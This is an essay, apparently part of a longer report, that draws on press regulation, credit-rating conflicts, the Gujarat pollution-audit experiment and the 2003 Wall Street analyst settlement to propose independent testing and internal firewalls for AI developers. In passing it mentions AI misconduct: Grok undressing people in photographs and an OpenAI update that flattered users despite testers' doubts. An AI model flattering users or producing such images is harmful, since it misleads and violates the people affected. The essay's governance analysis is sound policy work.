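Many newspapers object to recognition on principle, arguing that politicians whom they criticise could later tighten any law on press standards. Lord Hunt, the PCC's last chair, added that laws adapt too slowly. Leveson replied that his regulator could never stop an article from appearing, and that the recognition body would check how the regulator was run without judging what newspapers wrote. Some of the objecting publishers had joined Ireland's Press Council, which has statutory recognition. Leveson's safeguards answer most of the objection to his own plan, but a later Parliament could still change the law.

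The argument has some force for a company that moderates its own AI model. If a government could tell a developer how its chatbot must describe ministers, wars or elections, it would have a dangerous influence over what people read. Rules about political opinion, satire and disputed facts deserve the same caution for chatbots as for newspapers.

Most safety claims can be checked without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express. An examiner can find out, for example, whether Grok still undresses people in photographs, or whether anyone at OpenAI saw a flagged message about suicide. A law could guarantee the examiner's funding and access to the logs while letting the company write its own rules on political speech. Tests for hate speech or misinformation are harder to separate from judgments about opinion, because the examiner has to decide what counts as either.

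Leveson's ban on stopping publication also fits some AI risks poorly. A court can compensate someone for a false article, but a model that can break into computers may do enormous damage before anyone complains. Delaying its release is closer to grounding an unsafe aircraft than to censoring a newspaper, though a government could abuse the power to delay releases against a developer whose chatbot it disliked.

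Readers can find a newspaper's mistakes in what it publishes, but chatbot conversations are private. A body overseeing them would need to start its own investigations, which IPSO has never formally done.

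## Credit ratings and factory audits paid for by those examined

A company that sells bonds or a factory that needs a pollution audit usually picks and pays its own examiner, as X did, whereas British newspapers share a complaints body. Researchers can study how this arrangement affects honesty by comparing bond ratings with later defaults, and factory audits with a second measurement.

### How bond issuers came to pay

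A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating grades how likely the issuer is to repay it. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which long dominated the business together with Moody's, rates bonds from AAA down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade.

John Moody published the first such grades in 1909, in a book covering most listed American railroad bonds. They had no legal force and mostly reflected public information. Yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2023) that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield rose, meaning investors wanted a higher return to hold it.

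The agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, mention the spread of cheap photocopying at the time as one likely reason. Photocopying let subscribers easily pass the ratings on to people who hadn't paid. But an issuer wants everyone to see a good rating, and will pay for one that investors can read for free.

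Issuers have a strong interest in a high rating because many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must hold against a bond depends on its grade. The agency's fee is also at stake. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (0.0425%) for most bonds, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond, and it would negotiate other terms with frequent borrowers.

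### Shopping for the best grade

An issuer can consult several agencies and publish only the highest grade. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest, just as reporting only the best of many test scores makes an AI model look better than it is. If three unbiased agencies make independent errors of similar size, the highest of their grades will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. An agency that keeps losing business to more generous rivals also has a reason to relax its standards.

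Shopping for ratings is difficult with ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of those sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad grade by refusing to buy it. Shopping is much easier with structured products, in which a bank bundles many loans and sells claims on them in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, so the top layer can earn an AAA grade even if many of the loans are risky. An agency needs the bank's data to rate such a bundle, and the bank can withhold the data from an agency it expects to be strict.

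### S&P before and after 1974

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did, on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

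The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a full category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the fees caused the increase.

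The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but S&P might have been too harsh before. Agencies also use an issuer's confidential information only when the issuer is paying, so S&P may have learned good news about issuers once they started paying. However, more recent evidence is consistent with the evidence from the 1974 switch. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more about a company when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

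### Competition from Fitch

Many American policymakers hoped that more competition would make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, a third agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others. Becker and Milbourn compared the older agencies' ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006.

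S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch's market share grew. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. For individual bonds, the figure was about one in 17. The older agencies' ratings also matched bond prices less closely.

The grades also became worse at predicting default. One test compared companies that S&P graded below investment grade with those it graded investment grade. The lower-graded companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

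Fitch may have expanded in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where profits or borrowing were rising. They also found that accounting figures still predicted defaults well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't simply harder to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries.

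Results from other markets are mixed as well. When S&P began competing with A.M. Best to rate insurers, the content of the ratings improved, according to a study that Becker and Milbourn cite. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ratings after DBRS, another rival, gained share. It is unclear whether more competition corrupts ratings, but it does not reliably make them honest.

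### Adjustments to structured products

Becker and Milbourn did not study structured products, whose ratings failed most badly in the 2008 crisis. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured products built from other debts, using data from one leading agency. The agency's model calculated how large each CDO's AAA layer could safely be.

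The agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its model indicated. The adjustments were biggest where the model indicated the smallest layer, and Griffin and Tang could not explain them by the likely legitimate reasons. CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. If the agency's staff had been adding information that the model lacked, those CDOs should not have done worse.

Duflo and colleagues summarise a related study in which Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency. The surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore employed people who could make the better judgment, as OpenAI did before its flattery update.

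### Reputation as a safeguard

Rating agencies have a serious answer to these findings, which is that an issuer has no reason to buy a rating investors don't believe, so an agency that sells one false grade risks all its future business. Becker and Milbourn quote Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, as saying that his company was in a business where "reputational capital is more important". They also cite Covitz and Harrison, who studied 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

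The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid ratings are less biased than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage products and CDOs in the financial crisis, higher grades went with fewer defaults over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies could tell better products from worse ones, but it doesn't show that they set the grades at the right level, because raising every grade by two steps would leave the order unchanged. A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs that grade to keep representing the same level of risk.

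Reputation also works slowly. Agencies rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, so investors may wait a long time to discover that a grade was wrong. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007. If an agency expects such a boom to end, it may earn more by being lenient during the boom than by protecting its name for the quieter years afterwards. Becker and Milbourn think competition similarly weakens the incentive to protect a reputation, by shrinking the future profits an honest agency would protect.

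Investors sometimes want lenient ratings too. In 2007 McDaniel told Moody's board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such upgrades because they can then hold less capital against a high-yielding bond. Charging investors instead of issuers would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another, though perhaps a milder one.

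### Reforms after 2008

The first reforms still let issuers choose which agency to hire. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront for a review, even if they ended up disliking the result. But an issuer that disliked the result could still take its next job to another agency.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board under the SEC, the US markets regulator, choose which agency gave each structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, but could no longer have shopped around for the agency likely to give the highest one. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, Congress told the SEC to study the idea before acting on it. SEC staff reported in 2012 and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013, but it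 did not set up the board.

Opponents of assignment argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well. They also feared that investors would treat a rating from a government-assigned agency as officially approved. A board that wanted to reward accurate agencies would struggle to measure accuracy, because defaults take years to appear. These are real difficulties, although guaranteed work would make agencies careless only if the board ignored their performance. The large agencies and many issuers also had an interest in keeping the existing system.

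In 2011 the European Commission proposed making issuers in general change rating agencies every few years. The law that the EU adopted in 2013 requires this rotation only for re-securitisations, which are structured products made from other structured products. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same source for no more than four years before it has to step aside. Rotation stops an agency and an issuer from becoming too close, but the issuer still picks the next agency, so an agency with a reputation for leniency can expect plenty of work.

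Closer supervision may do some good even if those examined still pay. The study of governments' ratings found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate grades to win market share.

### Enron's auditor

Company audits have the same weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and another $27 million for consulting and other work. A critical audit could have cost Andersen that second income as well as the audit fee. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body under the SEC that inspects, investigates and can fine audit firms. The board inspects the largest firms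 every year. A compulsory levy funds it, so companies can't threaten to leave as British newspapers could. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which a reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published the results in 2013. The state's High Court had introduced private pollution audits in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants, lacked the staff to inspect them all properly, so the court ordered highly polluting plants to hire auditors. The auditors would visit three times a year, measure air and water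 pollution, and report to the board.

The court had included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. Gujarat also already had a rotation rule, under which no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards didn't work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, auditors often can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

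Everyone involved knew the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely read them, and manufacturers asked a court to scrap the audits as useless. In 2010 the judges refused and ordered the regulator to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they judged to need a private audit. They assigned 233 at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

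- Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Payment from a common pool. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from money that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
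- Accuracy bonuses. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had no warning, and the researchers did not give the results to the regulator. The researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

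Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting dust at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A reading in that range was convenient because it was legal but not suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range. They found 59% over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

The table shows the results for all pollutants, using the researchers' estimates:

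| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and made a clean report far more informative. Under the old system, at most 66% of the readings that auditors reported as legal really were (56 out of 85), compared with 56% of all readings, so a clean report from a plant's own auditor gave the regulator very little information. Under the new system, up to 92% of the readings reported as legal may have been legal.

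Some of the original gap may have an innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But plants that cleaned up for a visit would be unlikely to have readings just under the limit so often, and plants under the new system also knew the audit dates in advance.

The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting more truthfully when they had less to lose by it, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old ones.

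### The fall in pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants, including those that had never submitted an audit. This mattered because about 30% of plants in each group failed to submit one in a typical year, and the dirtiest had the most reason not to. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a fall of 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong.

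Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

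Honest audits reduced pollution most among the worst polluters because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, particularly about the harm the pollution did.

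### Which parts mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they thought some would fail alone. With fixed fees but no assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. If auditors were assigned but no one repeated their measurements, plants could still bribe them. An auditor paid too little would still have to skip measurements.

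The bonuses began only in the second year, and the timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Pollution readings in the new system's audits had been falling as plants cleaned up, but when the bonuses started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is weaker evidence than a random comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time.

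Repeat measurements may also have worked by themselves. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate under that system. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, since a firm that worked under both systems had the extra income in both.

Adding government inspectors seems to have done less. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development projects, the regulator in a parallel experiment used recently retired staff to double inspections from about two a year to four. The inspected plants received more citations for violations, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the final analysis by Duflo and colleagues, found no significant fall in average pollution.

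Some details would not apply to other kinds of audit. A college can measure factory waste in a day or so, while a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, and an examiner of an AI developer would probably need them too. Repeating a test of an AI model would also require access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

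### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted part of the package permanently. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012, but the High Court did not give permission until 2015. Since then, the regulator has used software to assign auditors at random across the state. Plants again pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor.

The repeat measurements did not continue. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* (2015) said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reported that officials were still only reading the audit reports. 3ie had paid for the original research and had reason to present it as a success, which makes this admission more believable. 3ie suggested that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence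 of existing auditors, might be to blame.

Losing the repeat measurements was serious because the regulator needs them to pay bonuses for accuracy and to find out whether false reports have returned. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to buy a good report in advance, but the plant could still offer the auditor money after the assignment. Duflo and colleagues warned that even with repeat measurements, the results might fade over time if the people taking the measurements began to collude with auditors.

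Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme, but neither had changed its rules by 2019. Neither had private auditors to reform, and plants in both states still certified their own compliance each year.

The national government went further in August 2025 with its Environment Audit Rules, which create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). The rules also provide for auditors to be assigned at random (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), but the government left the method of assignment and the fees to later guidelines (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*). In December 2026, India Briefing was still advising businesses on how to prepare (*India’s Environment Audit Rules*).

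State regulators can hire the new auditors to carry out inspections, and companies can hire them to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If the guidelines don't require random assignment for the audits that companies request, a factory will again be able to look for an auditor who will say it complies even if it doesn't.

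## Separating analysts from bankers inside Wall Street firms

Large Wall Street firms, like AI developers, had evaluators on their own staff, whereas factories and bond issuers hire outside firms to evaluate them. The Wall Street firms' investment bankers earned fees by selling companies' new shares and advising on mergers, while their research analysts told investors whether to buy those companies' shares. If an analyst rated a company's shares poorly, the bankers could lose that company as a client.

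In 2003 regulators made the biggest Wall Street firms separate their analysts from their bankers with a firewall, a set of rules that keeps two departments apart in pay, reporting lines and communication. Some of the rules lasted more than twenty years. Researchers have compared those firms with firms that didn't have to build a firewall, which gives some idea of what one might do inside an AI company.

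### The emails from Merrill Lynch

Henry Blodget led internet research at the investment bank Merrill Lynch from 1999 to 2001. His team graded shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), with one grade for the next twelve months and another for the longer term. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, he never gave an internet share a 4 or a 5. Banking revenue partly funded his department, which was not a profit centre, and Merrill considered analysts' help to the bankers when it set analysts' pay. Blodget estimated that in one year his group had worked on deals that brought Merrill about $115 million.

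In September 2000 Merrill won banking work from GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, and its analysts began preparing a rating. A junior analyst told Blodget there was no reason to own the shares, and that customers were losing their retirement savings because Merrill didn't want to anger GoTo's finance chief. The analyst also called the research team's independence from banking "a big lie". Research managers wanted to publish a 3-2, but a banker said nobody had an interest in seeing that grade. Merrill published a more favorable 3-1 in January 2001. Blodget answered "nothin" that day when an investor asked him what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees.

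Four months later, the shares had roughly doubled and Blodget privately called them "overdone", but Merrill's reports kept recommending them. On 25 May, GoTo told Merrill it was leaning towards another bank for its next share sale. Within hours, an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade that called the shares too expensive. Blodget had held the same view nearly three weeks earlier, when Merrill still hoped to earn the fees from the sale.

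Merrill already had a written policy against showing bankers unpublished ratings, and Blodget's group ignored it. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released the emails in April 2002. Merrill first called his conclusions "just plain wrong" and said he had taken the emails out of context (Out-Law News). Its chief executive apologised later that month (CNN/Money, 2002). Without admitting or denying the allegations, Blodget agreed to pay $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry (SEC, *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*, 2003).

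Merrill was right that a few emails can't establish how often bankers influenced ratings, but *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that banking conflicts made recommendations more optimistic, especially during the late-1990s boom.

### The terms of the 2003 settlement

Ten firms, including Merrill, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, signed the Global Research Analyst Settlement in April 2003, and two more accepted similar terms in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million for independent research, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The table uses the comparison of terms in *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

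| Subject | What the firms had to do | When the term ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Keep research from reporting to or through investment banking | 2010 |
| Pay and appraisals | Give bankers no say, and ignore banking revenue when setting analysts' pay | 2010 |
| Selling | Keep analysts out of pitches to clients and roadshows for investors | 2010 |
| Budget | Have senior management set research spending without bankers' input | After the SEC's consent in December 2025 |
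| Coverage | Give bankers no say in which companies analysts covered | After the SEC's consent in December 2025 |
| Offices | Put the two departments in physically separate places | After the SEC's consent in December 2025 |
| Contact | Have a research manager, lawyer or compliance officer handle or attend conversations about deals | After the SEC's consent in December 2025 |
| Independent research | Offer customers research from at least three outside providers for five years | July 2009 for most firms |

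The full terms, in the SEC's *Addendum A*, required a significant part of a lead analyst's pay to depend on measures of quality and accuracy, such as how well the analyst's ratings performed against those of other firms. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' ratings and price targets every quarter so that outsiders could check them later.

The contact rules still allowed some useful communication. Before a firm agreed to sell a company's shares, an internal committee could ask the analysts for their opinion. Bankers working on the deal could attend, but the firm also had to give the analysts a chance to speak to the committee without them.

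The independent research gave customers a second opinion. An outside consultant acceptable to the regulators chose the providers, none of which were allowed to do investment banking. The firm had to print an independent rating beside its own on most customers' trade confirmations and account statements.

Each firm also paid a monitor to check its new procedures, but the settlement limited the firm's influence over the monitor. Regulators had to approve the monitor, and the firm needed the SEC's permission to dismiss them. The monitor could not take other work from the firm during the review or for three years afterwards. If the firm and the monitor disagreed about a recommendation, SEC staff decided.

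### What remains in force

None of these undertakings still binds the firms. In 2010 a court removed many of them, mostly because similar rules covered the whole industry by then. The judge refused one request to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, because it would undermine the separation. On 5 December 2025 the SEC announced that it had consented to ending the rest (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and the court has since approved.

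The main replacement is Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American brokers. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, explains in *Time to Move On* that bankers still may not supervise analysts, review their draft reports or influence their pay. Analysts still may not seek banking business. Firms must have barriers that protect analysts from bankers, but each firm can decide when a conversation between them needs a chaperone.

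Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the Wall Street Journal that ending the settlement could corrupt analysts again. Cook replied that FINRA's rule applies to more than 250 other firms, while the settlement covered only a few. He also pointed out that in 2014 FINRA took action against several firms bound by the settlement because their analysts had still improperly sought business from a proposed share sale. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, and the case shows that the firewall was imperfect, but not that it was useless.

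### Effects on ratings

At one point before the reforms, analysts at investment banks and brokerages issued 35 "buy" ratings for every "sell". By June 2003 the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1, according to a study that GAO reviewed. But it had been falling since mid-2000, nearly two years before the first new rules, so the settlement can't explain most of the change.

A better test compares affiliated analysts, whose firms do business with the company they rate, with analysts whose firms do not. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) studied ratings from late 2000 to the end of 2004, before and after the new rules. After the rules took effect, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

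Kadan and colleagues tested the settlement and the industry-wide rules together. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that helps to separate their effects. They measured how far each rating from 1998 to 2009 differed from the median rating for the same share. They also counted more kinds of business as an affiliation, including debt sales and advice on mergers.

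At the 12 firms in the settlement, the bias of affiliated analysts fell by as much as 81%. A drop of 81% would take an analyst from half a grade too generous to about a tenth of a grade too generous. At other large banks, which had to follow only the industry-wide rules, the bias remained strong.

The bias that remained at the 12 firms came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New analysts showed none, and by 2009 the bias had disappeared. Larocque suggests that the firms had changed their culture, hiring or training. The 12 firms had also been investigated and fined, so the study can't separate the firewall's effect on the improvement from that of fear of another penalty.

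These results are the best argument against relying on industry-wide rules alone. But FINRA adopted Rule 2241 in 2015, six years after the study's data end, and it is stricter than the rules that failed at the other banks. Evidence from after 2025 will be a better test of whether the rule can keep analysts separate from bankers without the settlement.

### Effects on the usefulness and supply of research

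Ratings became less biased, but Kadan and colleagues found that their total information value fell. Optimistic ratings became more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became less so. One likely reason is that "sell" ratings had previously been so rare that each one was striking news. Many firms also replaced a five-grade scale with a three-grade one, which left analysts fewer ways to distinguish between companies.

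Researchers disagree about how much harm the old bias did. Agrawal and Chen found that share prices and trading reacted as if investors already discounted conflicted analysts' opinions. But GAO cites a study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari suggesting that misleading ratings moved wealth from individual investors to institutions. Both could be right if professionals knew which ratings to ignore and small investors did not. Twenty years after the settlement, a study reported in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* found that analysts' top picks had improved for institutions but not for small investors.

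The supply of research also shrank. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, Uyeda (2025), an SEC commissioner who supported ending the settlement, blames it for discouraging research on small and medium-sized companies and says the timing was no coincidence. This is plausible because banks had paid for research partly out of banking fees, and had less reason to once analysts could no longer help win those fees. But Cook, who also wanted the settlement to end, attributes the decline to several causes, and Uyeda himself mentions conflicting European rules on selling research.

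The firewall could also fail unnoticed for months. GAO reported that FINRA examined the settlement firms' compliance 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight cases, most of them minor. But at one firm, the system meant to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers had not worked for nearly nine months. Analysts and bankers could also meet outside the office. Because the settlement let firms link analysts' pay to the whole company's profits, analysts still knew that a harsh rating could cost them money.

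### A firewall inside an AI company

An AI company could copy most of the terms of the 2003 Wall Street settlement. Its safety testers would report to someone with no responsibility for the product's sales. Senior management would set the testers' budget, including their computing power, without input from the product team. The testers' pay would depend partly on how many serious faults they found before release and how many were found later by outsiders. The same rules could protect moderators from managers whose bonuses depend on user growth.

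The limits on contact would need adapting, because a tester often needs help from the engineers who built the model, while an analyst can judge a company from its accounts. Banning conversation between testers and engineers would make the tests worse, so the company could let them talk freely about faults and require a chaperone only when a product manager wants to discuss whether the model should pass.

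Even a good firewall might achieve less in an AI company than it did on Wall Street, for three reasons:

- Analysts publish their ratings, while testers usually report to their employer. When OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattery update, a firewall would have protected their opinion without making anyone act on it. Publishing the testers' verdict would at least let customers see when the company had overruled it.
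- Many AI employees own shares in their company. If its value depends on a few models, a tester who delays one of them could lose far more than an analyst who annoyed one banking client.
- Several analysts rate the same share, so Larocque and her colleagues could measure bias against the median. Usually only the developer's staff test an unreleased model thoroughly. Without outside testers, nobody could tell whether the firewall had worked.

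The settlement's independent research offers a partial solution to the third problem. A developer could pay for tests by outsiders it did not choose and publish their results beside its own.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety to people outside management. OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

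The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business and reached terms with Delaware's attorney general. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company. But the foundation received about a quarter of that company's shares in the reorganisation, so it also gains financially when OpenAI's products succeed.

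Outsiders know little about how the committee has used these powers. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra but attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns, so it is not clear evidence that the committee used its powers. Publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed and changed would reveal few secrets.

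When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, the trust had a special class of shares that would let it choose a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their successors in consultation with the company. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's appointments to the board include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

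The trust was not designed to approve or block individual models. If the trustees think the company is being reckless, they can replace the directors they chose, and the directors can replace the chief executive. That is a powerful threat but a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

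Unlike a firewall, which protects the people who produce the evidence, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust oversee the people who act on it. An independent committee can still make a bad decision if a product manager softens the test report before the committee sees it. Committee members would be harder to mislead if testers could brief them without managers in the room, as analysts could under the settlement, and if the committee had money to commission its own tests.

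### Separate owners

Some people thought the 2003 settlement didn't go far enough. A consumer group told GAO that regulators could eliminate the conflict by banning firms from doing both banking and research. This would have been structural separation, a rule that bars one owner from holding both roles.

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made the general case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Companies such as Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells its own goods there, can rank their products above their competitors' and use data on competitors' sales to decide what to copy. A regulator can forbid this, but must then detect each violation inside a company that holds the evidence. Separate ownership removes the incentive to cheat, and a regulator can check who owns a business more easily than how its staff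 behave every day. Khan pointed out that American law has often required such separation. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

Two other law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, applied this idea to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their proposals include barring a company that controls one layer from operating in another. Without such a rule, a cloud company that also trains models could give rival developers worse service or charge them higher prices.

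Both works are mainly about market power, so their arguments support some separations better than others when the aim is safety. They make a good case for separating a social network from a chatbot, because a separately owned X would have been freer to suspend Grok. X would still have wanted its users' attention, but it would have had no stake in Grok's reputation.

The case for separating testers from developers is weaker. Credit rating agencies were always separate from the bond issuers they rated, but S&P still gave higher ratings when issuers began to pay. A separately owned testing company that depended on developers' fees would have the same problem. Separation would help only if someone other than the developer chose and paid the tester.

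Separation would also have drawbacks. Merrill's analysts examined companies before the bank agreed to sell their shares, and sometimes vetoed deals they could not support. A full split would have removed that early check. A separate testing company might see a model only when it was nearly finished, when problems are harder to fix. It would also need its own computing power and security, and sending it an unreleased model would give thieves another place to steal from. The decline in research on small companies suggests that nobody will pay for enough testing of less popular models once testing no longer helps to sell them.

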